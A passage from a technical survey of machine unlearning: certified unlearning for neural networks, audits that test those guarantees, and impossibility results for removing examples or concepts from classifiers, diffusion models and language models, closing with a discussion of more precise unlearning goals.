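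### How far certificates reach neural networks

The proof that bounds the noise requires only that the loss have a single minimum, so it also covers a few non-convex problems, such as principal component analysis. But a neural network's loss has many minima, so an unlearned network and a retrained one can perform equally well with completely different weights. In that case, there is no small Δ for the noise to hide. The survey *SoK* (2026) calls this a key barrier to certifying deep networks.

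One workaround is to certify only the last layer. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) freezes the rest of the network, which leaves a simple convex problem. It also fits the noise to the deleted record, whereas earlier methods add enough for the worst possible record, so an ordinary record needs less noise. However, when training itself is noisy, the paper's full guarantee applies only to ridge regression, a form of linear regression. A certificate for the last layer also wouldn't cover frozen layers that had learned from the deleted record.

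*Model clipping*, also called noisy fine-tuning, works for any network. It first shrinks the weights to fit inside a small ball, so that any two models must be close together. It then trains on the retain set, adding noise at every step to hide the remaining difference. Ordinary training on the retain set then restores the model's performance. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested the method on a small image classifier with a target of ε = 1. They reduced the norm of the weight vector from as much as 30 to at most 0.2 and added noise of 0.1 to each weight, which can't have left much of the original model. Unlearning still took much less computation than retraining from scratch, with 50 passes through the data compared with 400 for the original training.

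*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) reports that the noise in this method can severely reduce accuracy. The paper proposes adding the noise to one block of weights at a time, which keeps the same guarantee and loses less accuracy.

*Rewind-to-delete* returns to weights saved earlier in training, resumes training on the retain set, and adds noise once at the end. Its proof requires every training step to use the whole data set, and the noise it needs grows exponentially with the number of steps. Sarmasarkar and colleagues therefore trained for only 40 steps, and their CIFAR-100 classifier was about 4% accurate even before unlearning, so the guarantee had little practical value.

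### When deletions change the mix of data

Another common approach is a *Newton step*, which approximates the loss on the retain set by a bowl around the original weights and jumps straight to the bottom:

new weights = original weights − (curvature + damping)⁻¹ × gradient on the retain set

The damping is a constant that makes the approximation convex even where the real loss isn't. The developer then adds noise to mask the error in the update.

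Real deletion requests are seldom a random sample. If most of them come from patients with one disease, the remaining records have a different mix of diseases, and the retrained model is farther from the original. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, from January 2026, shows that the approximation error in earlier certificates can grow with the square of this distance. The proof also has to assume the largest curvature anywhere between the two models. Together, the distance and the worst-case curvature make Δ so large that the noise ruins the model.

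The paper's method takes several smaller Newton steps, each inside a *trust region* where a quadratic approximation of the loss is accurate. The algorithm rejects a step and halves the region if the loss falls by less than a tenth of the predicted amount, and doubles the region if it falls by at least nine tenths. The steps get closer to the retrained model, and the proof can use the curvature inside each region instead of the worst-case curvature anywhere, so less noise is enough for the guarantee.

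In the tests, deletions came mostly from particular categories. The table shows how far the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell below the retrained model's:

| Data set | One Newton step: gap | Trust region: gap | One Newton step: time | Trust region: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 4.18 | 1.37 | 14 s | 48 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.28 | 3.15 | 48 s | 158 s |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 11.20 | 4.09 | 105 s | 355 s |

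The new method removes about two thirds of the gap but takes more than three times as long, though it is still faster than retraining. Some of the improvement on CIFAR-10 arises because the retrained model for the trust-region test happened to score 1.6 points lower. The unlearned models themselves scored 73.6 and 69.2.

The certificate still depends on the damped loss being convex at every point the algorithm visits, and the developer has to estimate the curvature from the network. If the estimate is too low, the algorithm adds too little noise and the guarantee fails with no visible sign.

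### Auditing the guarantees

Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested such guarantees in July 2026. They set aside 4,500 CIFAR-100 images and divided them into batches. In each run, they trained a model on the retain set plus a random half of the batches and then unlearned that half. An auditor who saw only the final model had to guess which batches had been in the training data. A true guarantee limits how often the auditor can be right, so a high success rate rules out every ε below some value with 95% confidence.

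These are the resulting lower bounds on ε. In one test the forget images were a random sample, and in the other they came from categories that hardly appeared in the retain set:

| Method | Guarantee for this network? | Random images | Separate categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model clipping | Yes | About 0 | About 0 |
| Rewind-to-delete | Yes | Very small | Very small |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | No | 81.5 | 84 |
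| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | No | 79.5 | 86 |
| Alternating ascent and descent | No | 96–101 | 0–66 |
| Newton step with noise | Only if the loss is convex | 142.5 | 10 |

The highest bound belongs to a one-step Newton method whose certificate assumes a convex loss. The trust-region paper set out to improve this method, but the audit didn't include the trust-region version, which would be a good candidate for the next one.

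The gap between the two groups is probably real, but smaller than it looks from the numbers. A bound of 80 applies to the forget set as a whole, where many slightly informed guesses add up, so it doesn't mean that an attacker can be practically certain about any one image. By the audit's formula, getting about two thirds of 3,000 guesses right is enough to produce a bound of 80.

The team also used one image per batch for methods without a guarantee but 750 for methods with a guarantee, because smaller batches gave the auditor no usable signal. With only six batches to guess, even a perfect auditor couldn't have established an ε much above 4. Gradient ascent's bound fell from about 80 to at most 1.3 when the team tested it with batches of 500. A bound near zero therefore shows only that this auditor failed to find a leak. Two of the three researchers also helped to develop model clipping,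 so an audit by another team would be useful.

The calculation also assumes that δ is zero, but certificates based on this kind of noise have a small positive δ. With 3,000 guesses, even a δ of one in ten billion would make the bound meaningless. The audit hasn't strictly disproved the Newton method's certificate, although such a high success rate is strong evidence against it in practice.

Methods without guarantees sometimes leak less than this. On a small language model trained on Shakespeare's plays, gradient ascent had a bound of 0.17, compared with 16 for fine-tuning on the retain set.

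### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate doesn't cover anything the model can also learn from the retain set. If the retained record of the patient's sister mentions a family history of the same disease, the hospital's model can still connect the family with that disease, even when ε = 0. The gap is much larger for knowledge removal, where the forget set is only a sample of the relevant texts.

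Certificates help against some kinds of relearning. Further training is a way of processing the released weights, and no processing can reveal more about the deleted examples than ε and δ allow. Training a certified model on harmless text therefore can't uncover hidden traces of those examples, although it did with many of the empirical methods. But a certificate can't stop someone who has the deleted texts from teaching them to the model again.

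This protection also depends on certifying the weights themselves. *The Unseen Threat* suggests that certifying only what people can read from a model's outputs is more practical for complex networks. Such a guarantee might be enough while the model stays on the hospital's servers, but it would protect much less against relearning once the weights are public.

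## Is the conflict unavoidable, or a fault of current methods?

The answer depends on whether the goal is to remove training examples or knowledge. Retraining a model without the target examples shows that it can forget them and still work well on everything else, so the difficulty in example removal is producing such a model with less computation than retraining takes. In knowledge removal, part of the conflict is in the request itself, because the facts that should stay may imply the ones that should go.

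Since October 2025, researchers have also proved three impossibility results. One is about how much unlearning must change an image generator, and the other two are about algorithms that have no access to the retain set.

### Overlapping concepts in image generators

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until it has a picture that fits the prompt. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, September 2026) proves a lower bound on the side effects on other concepts when such a model has to forget a concept like "horse".

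They recorded the activations in one layer halfway through generation. The activations from all the prompts that produce a horse form a region, and so do those for donkeys or castles. Regions of related concepts often overlap. The theorem is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

with these symbols:

- κ (kappa) is the share of the horse region's volume that other concepts' regions also cover, after enlarging every region slightly.
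- ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws a horse.
- L is the most that the probability of drawing a concept can change when the activations move by one unit.
- γ is the average distance that the activations move for prompts about other concepts.

For horses, the team estimated κ at 0.81 and L at 0.174. If ε is 0.05, the activations for other concepts must move by an average of at least 0.81 × 0.95/0.174, or about 4.4 units. For castles, κ is only 0.27, so the minimum is about 1.5 units.

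The proof starts with a prompt that always produces a horse. After unlearning, the probability of a horse must be at most ε. Since this probability can change by at most L per unit of movement in the activations, the activations for this prompt must move by at least (1 − ε)/L. A share κ of the horse region also belongs to other concepts, so, according to the proof, the activations for at least a share κ of the prompts about other concepts must move just as far.

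This argument has two weak steps. The first assumes that erasure must move every activation in the horse region. An edit to a later layer could replace the horse with something else without moving the measured activations. Wang and colleagues treat L as a constant for the whole network, but they estimated it by varying prompts in the original model, not by comparing the original with edited models. However, all six methods they checked did move the activations for horse prompts.

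The assumption is even harder to justify for a donkey prompt whose activations lie in the horse region. That prompt never produced a horse, so removing horses gives no reason to change it. The original model evidently distinguishes it from a horse prompt, because it draws a different animal for each. An algorithm that used the same information could in principle move the horse prompt and leave the donkey prompt alone, but the assumption excludes such an algorithm.

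The step from overlapping volume to average damage is also doubtful, because κ is a share of the horse region and γ is an average over prompts about everything else. The team's main tests used 65 concepts, seven of which counted as neighbours of "horse". Even if every prompt about those seven fell inside the horse region, they would make up only 11% of the prompts about the other 64 concepts, not 81%. The minimum average movement would then be about 0.6 instead of 4.4. The proof relies on an explicit assumption for this step. The team says the assumption holds when activations are spread roughly evenly within each region, but an even spread isn't enough. A limit on the damage to neighbours alone would be more plausible, but it would depend on how much of the donkey region overlaps with the horse region, which κ doesn't measure.

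### What thirteen methods did

The experiments are informative even if the proof is not fully convincing. Wang and colleagues applied 13 methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and removed dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles, one at a time. Direct prompts named the target. Indirect prompts only hinted at it, for example by mentioning a jockey and a racetrack. The neighbour score is how often a classifier recognised related concepts in the pictures, as a percentage of the original model's rate. These are averages over the five targets:

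| Method | Target removed (direct prompts) | Target still appears (indirect prompts) | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 58.7% | 100 |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0 |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5 |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1 |

STEREO searches for inputs that bring the target back and then suppresses everything they have in common, which removes the target almost completely but ruins most related concepts. SEOT alters only the encoded prompt, not the weights. It preserves neighbours well, but the target still appeared in 24.5% of the indirect tests. None of the 13 methods removed more than 90% of the target and also kept a neighbour score above 80. TRUST, which trains only the neurons most associated with the target, came closest, with 94.2% removal and a neighbour score of 76.4.

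The same table shows that much of the damage is avoidable. SLD, which steers each generation step away from the target, removed nearly as much as STEREO, leaked less and had more than three times STEREO's neighbour score. STEREO therefore did far more damage than the overlap requires. Comparing existing methods can't show how much damage is unavoidable, since a future method might do less.

There is some evidence that overlap makes unlearning harder. STEREO's neighbour score fell steadily as κ rose, from 32.0 for castles to 1.8 for dogs. But with five more targets and four methods, the average score fell only from 65.0 to 58.8.

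A more direct test measured how far STEREO moved the activations of neighbouring concepts. The distance rose from 75.9 for castles to 257.0 for dogs, almost exactly in proportion to κ. But the test measured movement in a different layer from κ. In the layer used for movement, castles and cats overlap with their neighbours about equally (0.39 and 0.36), yet the movement was three times as large for cats. The close match with κ may therefore be partly luck.

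How much a subject overlaps with a model's other knowledge also depends on how the model was trained. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) describes six language models, each with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia with a procedure that steers what a model learns from biology texts towards particular weights. Researchers applied the procedure more strongly in some models than in others. When they used RMU or a weighted form of gradient ascent to unlearn biology, the models with the best-separated biology knowledge lost about a quarter as much retained performance as the most entangled one at the same level of forgetting. With a third method, the loss was smaller by a factor of only 1.3. A developer who expects to remove a subject later can therefore reduce the conflict during training, but this doesn't help with a model that already exists.

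### When the order of training matters

Developers usually train a language model in stages, such as general text first, then instructions, then safety. Two models that go through the same stages in different orders can end up with different weights. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) asked whether one algorithm using only gradients from the forget set could make both behave like the retrained model. Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO use only these gradients when they have no retain loss.

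The theorem covers linear regression with more weights than training examples. Suppose a developer trains two models on the same two data sets in opposite orders, then runs the same gradient ascent on both. The gap between the models' predictions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so after enough steps at most one of the two can be close to the retrained model.

The key step in the proof is short. In linear regression, the gradient changes in proportion to the weights, so each step of gradient ascent changes the difference D between the two models' weights by a fixed rule:

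new D = (I + M) × old D

Here the I term leaves D unchanged, and the M term makes it grow in the directions that affect predictions on the forget set. M depends only on the forget set and the learning rate, so it is the same for both models. If D grows by 10% per step in one of these directions, a difference of 0.01 becomes 1.2 after 50 steps and 138 after 100.

The theorem is less informative about short runs, because the proof guarantees failure only after some number of steps. Gradient ascent on this kind of loss eventually ruins any model, whatever its training history. Retraining in stages would give a different reference model for each order, but gradient ascent would still fail in the long run, because the two reference models stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models keep separating.

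Yu and colleagues then tested whether order matters within the first few steps in real language models. They took five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights and fine-tuned each on four data sets: general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, while the other three stages kept their order. The team then made every model unlearn the refusals, which they chose purely as a test case. The table shows how much the average log probability of a refusal fell in the Llama model with 8 billion weights, so a higher number means more forgetting:

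| Position of the refusals in training | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Last | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when it came straight after learning. The side effects also depended on the order. After gradient ascent on the largest Qwen model, math accuracy rose by 6 points for one order and fell by 22.5 points for another.

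Training order also affected whether forgetting carried over to a paraphrase. In a smaller experiment, the team taught a Llama model a refusal and two differently worded answers to each of 40 unsafe requests, then made it unlearn one of the answers. Only the targeted wording became less likely in four of the six possible training orders, while both wordings did in the other two. Some of the under-forgetting in other studies may therefore come from the model's training history rather than the unlearning algorithm.

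These experiments show that an algorithm's results vary with a history it has no access to. They don't measure how far any result is from the target, because they include no retrained model for comparison.

Yu and colleagues summarise the problem as three properties, of which an algorithm can have at most two when training happens in stages:

- It works without knowing the order of training.
- It matches the retrained model.
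- It uses only gradients from the forget set.

They explicitly leave out algorithms that use retain data, methods that prepare for unlearning during training, and certified methods.

### When the model doesn't contain enough information

A theorem in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, October 2026) is broader in one respect, because it covers every algorithm whose only inputs are the trained model and the forget set, whether or not it uses gradients. The paper starts from the fact that different data sets can produce the same model.

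Suppose the hospital's model is a single cut-off, the lowest blood reading among patients with a disease. The sick patients' readings could be 50, 60 and 90, or they could be 50, 80 and 90. The cut-off is 50 in both cases. If the patient with the reading of 50 asks for deletion, the new cut-off should be 60 in the first case and 80 in the second. An algorithm that receives only "cut-off 50, delete 50" has the same input in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

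Randomizing the algorithm doesn't solve this. Suppose ten data sets give the same model but ten very different retrained models. The algorithm has one output distribution for all ten, and it must give each retrained model a reasonable probability. The probabilities can't add up to more than 1, which limits how closely the output can match each one. A privacy parameter ε, similar to the one in certified unlearning, must therefore be at least about ln 10, or 2.3, and higher if the algorithm has to be precise. For one standard classifier, a support vector machine, the retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart, so no finite ε works for every data set, even when only one example has to be removed.

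The proof assumes that the algorithm leaves a model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to delete. Without this condition, an algorithm could pass by always returning the same useless model.

Radić and colleagues also calculate how much information a model would need to store for forget-only unlearning to work. Suppose there are 1,024,000 possible readings and 1,000 patients. In their construction, the ordinary cut-off carries log₂(1,024,000/1,000) = 10 bits of information about the data. A model that supports exact deletion of up to 100 patients needs about 1,000 bits, because somebody could run the algorithm on different deletion requests and read off the second-lowest value, then the third, and so on. All of those values must therefore already be in the model.

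The conflict doesn't arise if a model stores its whole training set, because the unlearning algorithm can extract the data, remove the patient's record and retrain on the rest. This would be a bad solution for the hospital, since anybody with the weights could extract everyone else's records too.

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every data set and every request, so it doesn't show that forget-only unlearning fails on ordinary requests. Large neural networks memorise a good deal of their training data anyway, and it is not yet known whether an algorithm could use that information to unlearn reliably.

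### What access to the other data changes

A hospital that still has its patients' records can avoid the limits that both theorems place on forget-only methods. In the cut-off example, it only has to look up the next reading. Records of the training process, such as the saved weights in SISA, can also help. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) uses retain data more selectively. Its method first forgets the target while protecting the retained examples less related to it, then repairs accuracy on those that most resemble the forget set. The paper reports a better balance than earlier methods on image classification and language-model safety tests.

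For a large language model, processing even a small part of the retain set can take a lot of compute. The two theorems matter most for people who download a published model, because they usually don't have the training data.

However, the theorems can't explain most of the failures in published comparisons. Gradient difference, RMU and the better versions of NPO all train on retain data, and they still damage knowledge or leave traces of the target. Some of these failures may happen because the retain sample is too small or unsuitable. For example, better training data greatly reduced under-forgetting on SUITE. But no theorem so far shows that an algorithm with a good retain set must fail.

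### The retrained model shows that a good result exists

When the goal is to remove specific training examples, a model that meets the definition always exists, because retraining without them produces one. On MUSE's news articles, the retrained model scored much lower than the original on questions about the forget set and almost as well on the retain questions. It also has no hidden knowledge of the deleted articles that further training could restore. Forgetting, retention and resistance to relearning are therefore compatible in this case.

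If the deleted examples taught the model a general skill, the retrained model will still be worse at it, but that loss is part of the requested removal rather than collateral forgetting.

The overlap theorem doesn't contradict this. A generator retrained without pictures of horses would probably still draw good donkeys, although they might be a little worse if the horses had helped it learn about similar animals. Its activations could be completely different from the original model's, because retraining starts from new random weights. γ would then be very large even though the donkeys looked fine. The theorem therefore sets a minimum for how much the activations must change, but it doesn't limit how good the remaining pictures can be. The one-step gradient threshold is also limited, because it applies only near the current weights.

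*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes another existence argument, for knowledge that a model gained through fine-tuning. A developer who kept the earlier weights can go back to them, which removes the new knowledge and leaves the model as capable as it was before fine-tuning. But this also removes everything else the model learned in the same round of fine-tuning. On TOFU, it would delete all the invented authors, not just those in the forget set.

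For knowledge from the original training, they prove that some loss is unavoidable under certain assumptions:

loss of retained knowledge ≥ μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

In this formula, γ is how far the score on the target must fall, K is the most that this score can change per unit of movement in the weights, and ε₀ is the most that retained knowledge can initially improve per unit of movement. μ sets a penalty that grows with the square of the distance the weights move. With γ = 2, K = 1, μ = 0.5 and ε₀ = 0.1, the loss is at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

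Chew and colleagues argue that forgetting requires the weights to move some minimum distance, and that the penalty for moving that far outweighs any possible improvement. But their proof assumes that *every* direction of movement carries this penalty, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. In a network with billions of weights, some directions might lower the target score and hardly affect anything else. They acknowledge that the assumption is strong and that their result doesn't guarantee damage in every case.

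Their experiments on two models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA (7 billion weights) and Qwen (8 billion), do support a difference between the two kinds of knowledge. With NPO, both models' recall of fine-tuned facts about invented people and landmarks fell sharply in the first pass through the data, while their knowledge of real people and landmarks declined much more slowly. This fits Deeb and Roger's suspicion that fine-tuned facts, like those in TOFU, are easier to remove.

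The same study shows that poor tuning can cause much of the conflict. Across many settings of nine methods, the LLaVA model often lost about as much of the knowledge it was meant to keep as of the knowledge it was meant to forget, but the best settings did far better. Tuning could also change how the methods ranked. RMU clearly beat KL Min, a form of gradient ascent, at one learning rate but lost by a wide margin at a rate five times as high.

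After tuning, SCRUB lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures of the forgotten subjects from 88.8% to 3.1%, while accuracy on the corresponding retain questions fell only from 86.7% to 84.1%. But when the question named the subject and included no picture, the model still answered correctly 41.2% of the time. SCRUB had removed most of the model's ability to recognise the subjects but left a good deal of the information about them in place.

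### When the remaining knowledge implies the target

The existence argument is much weaker for knowledge removal, where it may not be clear which model would count as a success. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that should forget tigers. The model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Even if a developer removes the concept "tiger" perfectly, "big" and "striped" must remain because the concept "zebra" depends on them. A user can then describe an animal as a big striped cat and ask questions about it.

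In *ununlearning*, a user puts the forgotten knowledge back in the prompt, and the model reasons with it as if it had never forgotten. This relies on *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to learn new facts or tasks from a prompt without changing its weights. Even exact unlearning can't prevent it, because a model that never saw the word "bomb" may still know enough chemistry to use a description of one.

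Shumailov and colleagues' argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. How far it holds in practice depends on how much the user must already know. A model that needs the whole recipe in the prompt adds little, but if one harmless definition is enough, unlearning has achieved almost nothing. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use dangerous information from a prompt, which is some evidence that the problem is real.

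The argument doesn't apply to privacy requests, which Shumailov and colleagues explicitly exclude. If a doctor types a patient's diagnosis into the prompt and the model repeats it, the model hasn't revealed anything from the patient's deleted record.

But a model can also *infer* private information. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a case much like the hospital's. A developer retrains a model without one woman's data, and a user then enters the woman's address and other public details. The model combines these with what it learned from similar people and correctly guesses her state of health. Retraining has removed her record, but she may still feel that her privacy has been breached.

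They also describe CommonCanvas, an image generator that can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse even though its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of him. Its developers used only pictures with Creative Commons licences, but these included people's personal photographs from places such as Disney World. CommonCanvas is in effect the model that retraining without the unlicensed pictures would produce, so even exact removal can fail to stop a model from drawing the character.

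Removing more data creates the opposite problem. To stop a generator from drawing Spider-Man, a developer could delete everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue, but that would remove a great deal that nobody objected to. Similarly, someone could work out the formulas of toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, but few people would want a model without that knowledge.

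When the target can be deduced from retained facts, as with the Weasley siblings, the conflict between forgetting and retention is partly logical. The developer has to give up some of those facts, accept that the target can be deduced, or control the model's outputs instead of the information it stores.

### More precise goals

Bogen and colleagues recommend first deciding whether a request requires removal or suppression. A patient who never consented to the use of her record may want the hospital to remove it, even if the model's answers barely change. A film studio may care only about what an image generator produces, so an output filter might serve it better. Bogen and colleagues expect imperfect results either way, and suggest that courts and regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts. They also warn policymakers against expecting a general-purpose model that can do "everything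 but X".

A filter that blocks Spider-Man has to recognise Spider-Man, so the whole system still contains that knowledge even if the generator doesn't. Also, once a developer publishes the weights, other people can run the model without the filter.

For hazardous knowledge, a realistic goal might be to make the model less helpful to someone who doesn't already have that knowledge, and to make the knowledge difficult to restore. This goal is weaker than making every dangerous answer impossible, but a developer can test whether it has been met.

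With the goals stated this way, the conflicts divide roughly as follows:

| Conflict | What looks unavoidable | What better methods or data could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting examples and keeping other abilities | Loss of skills that depended on the deleted examples | Damage beyond the retrained model's |
| Forgetting a subject and keeping adjacent knowledge | Loss of facts that imply the target, if nobody may deduce it | Loss of facts that merely resemble the target |
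| Low cost and a match with the retrained model | Failure on some requests without retain data or stored information | Extra computation when the retain set is available |
| Retention and resistance to relearning | Someone with the missing texts can teach them again | Recovery of knowledge hidden in the weights |
| Forgetting and privacy | Differences that show up when someone compares the old and new models | Unusually high loss on the deleted record |

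The first row covers most of what the image-classifier studies measured, so the failures they found are mainly due to the methods. WMDP is harder to classify because RMU's damage to introductory virology could be partly necessary, if some of that virology helps a model work out the hazardous answers. Nobody has a reference model that separates the necessary damage from the rest, so the benchmark can't show how much of it a better algorithm could avoid.
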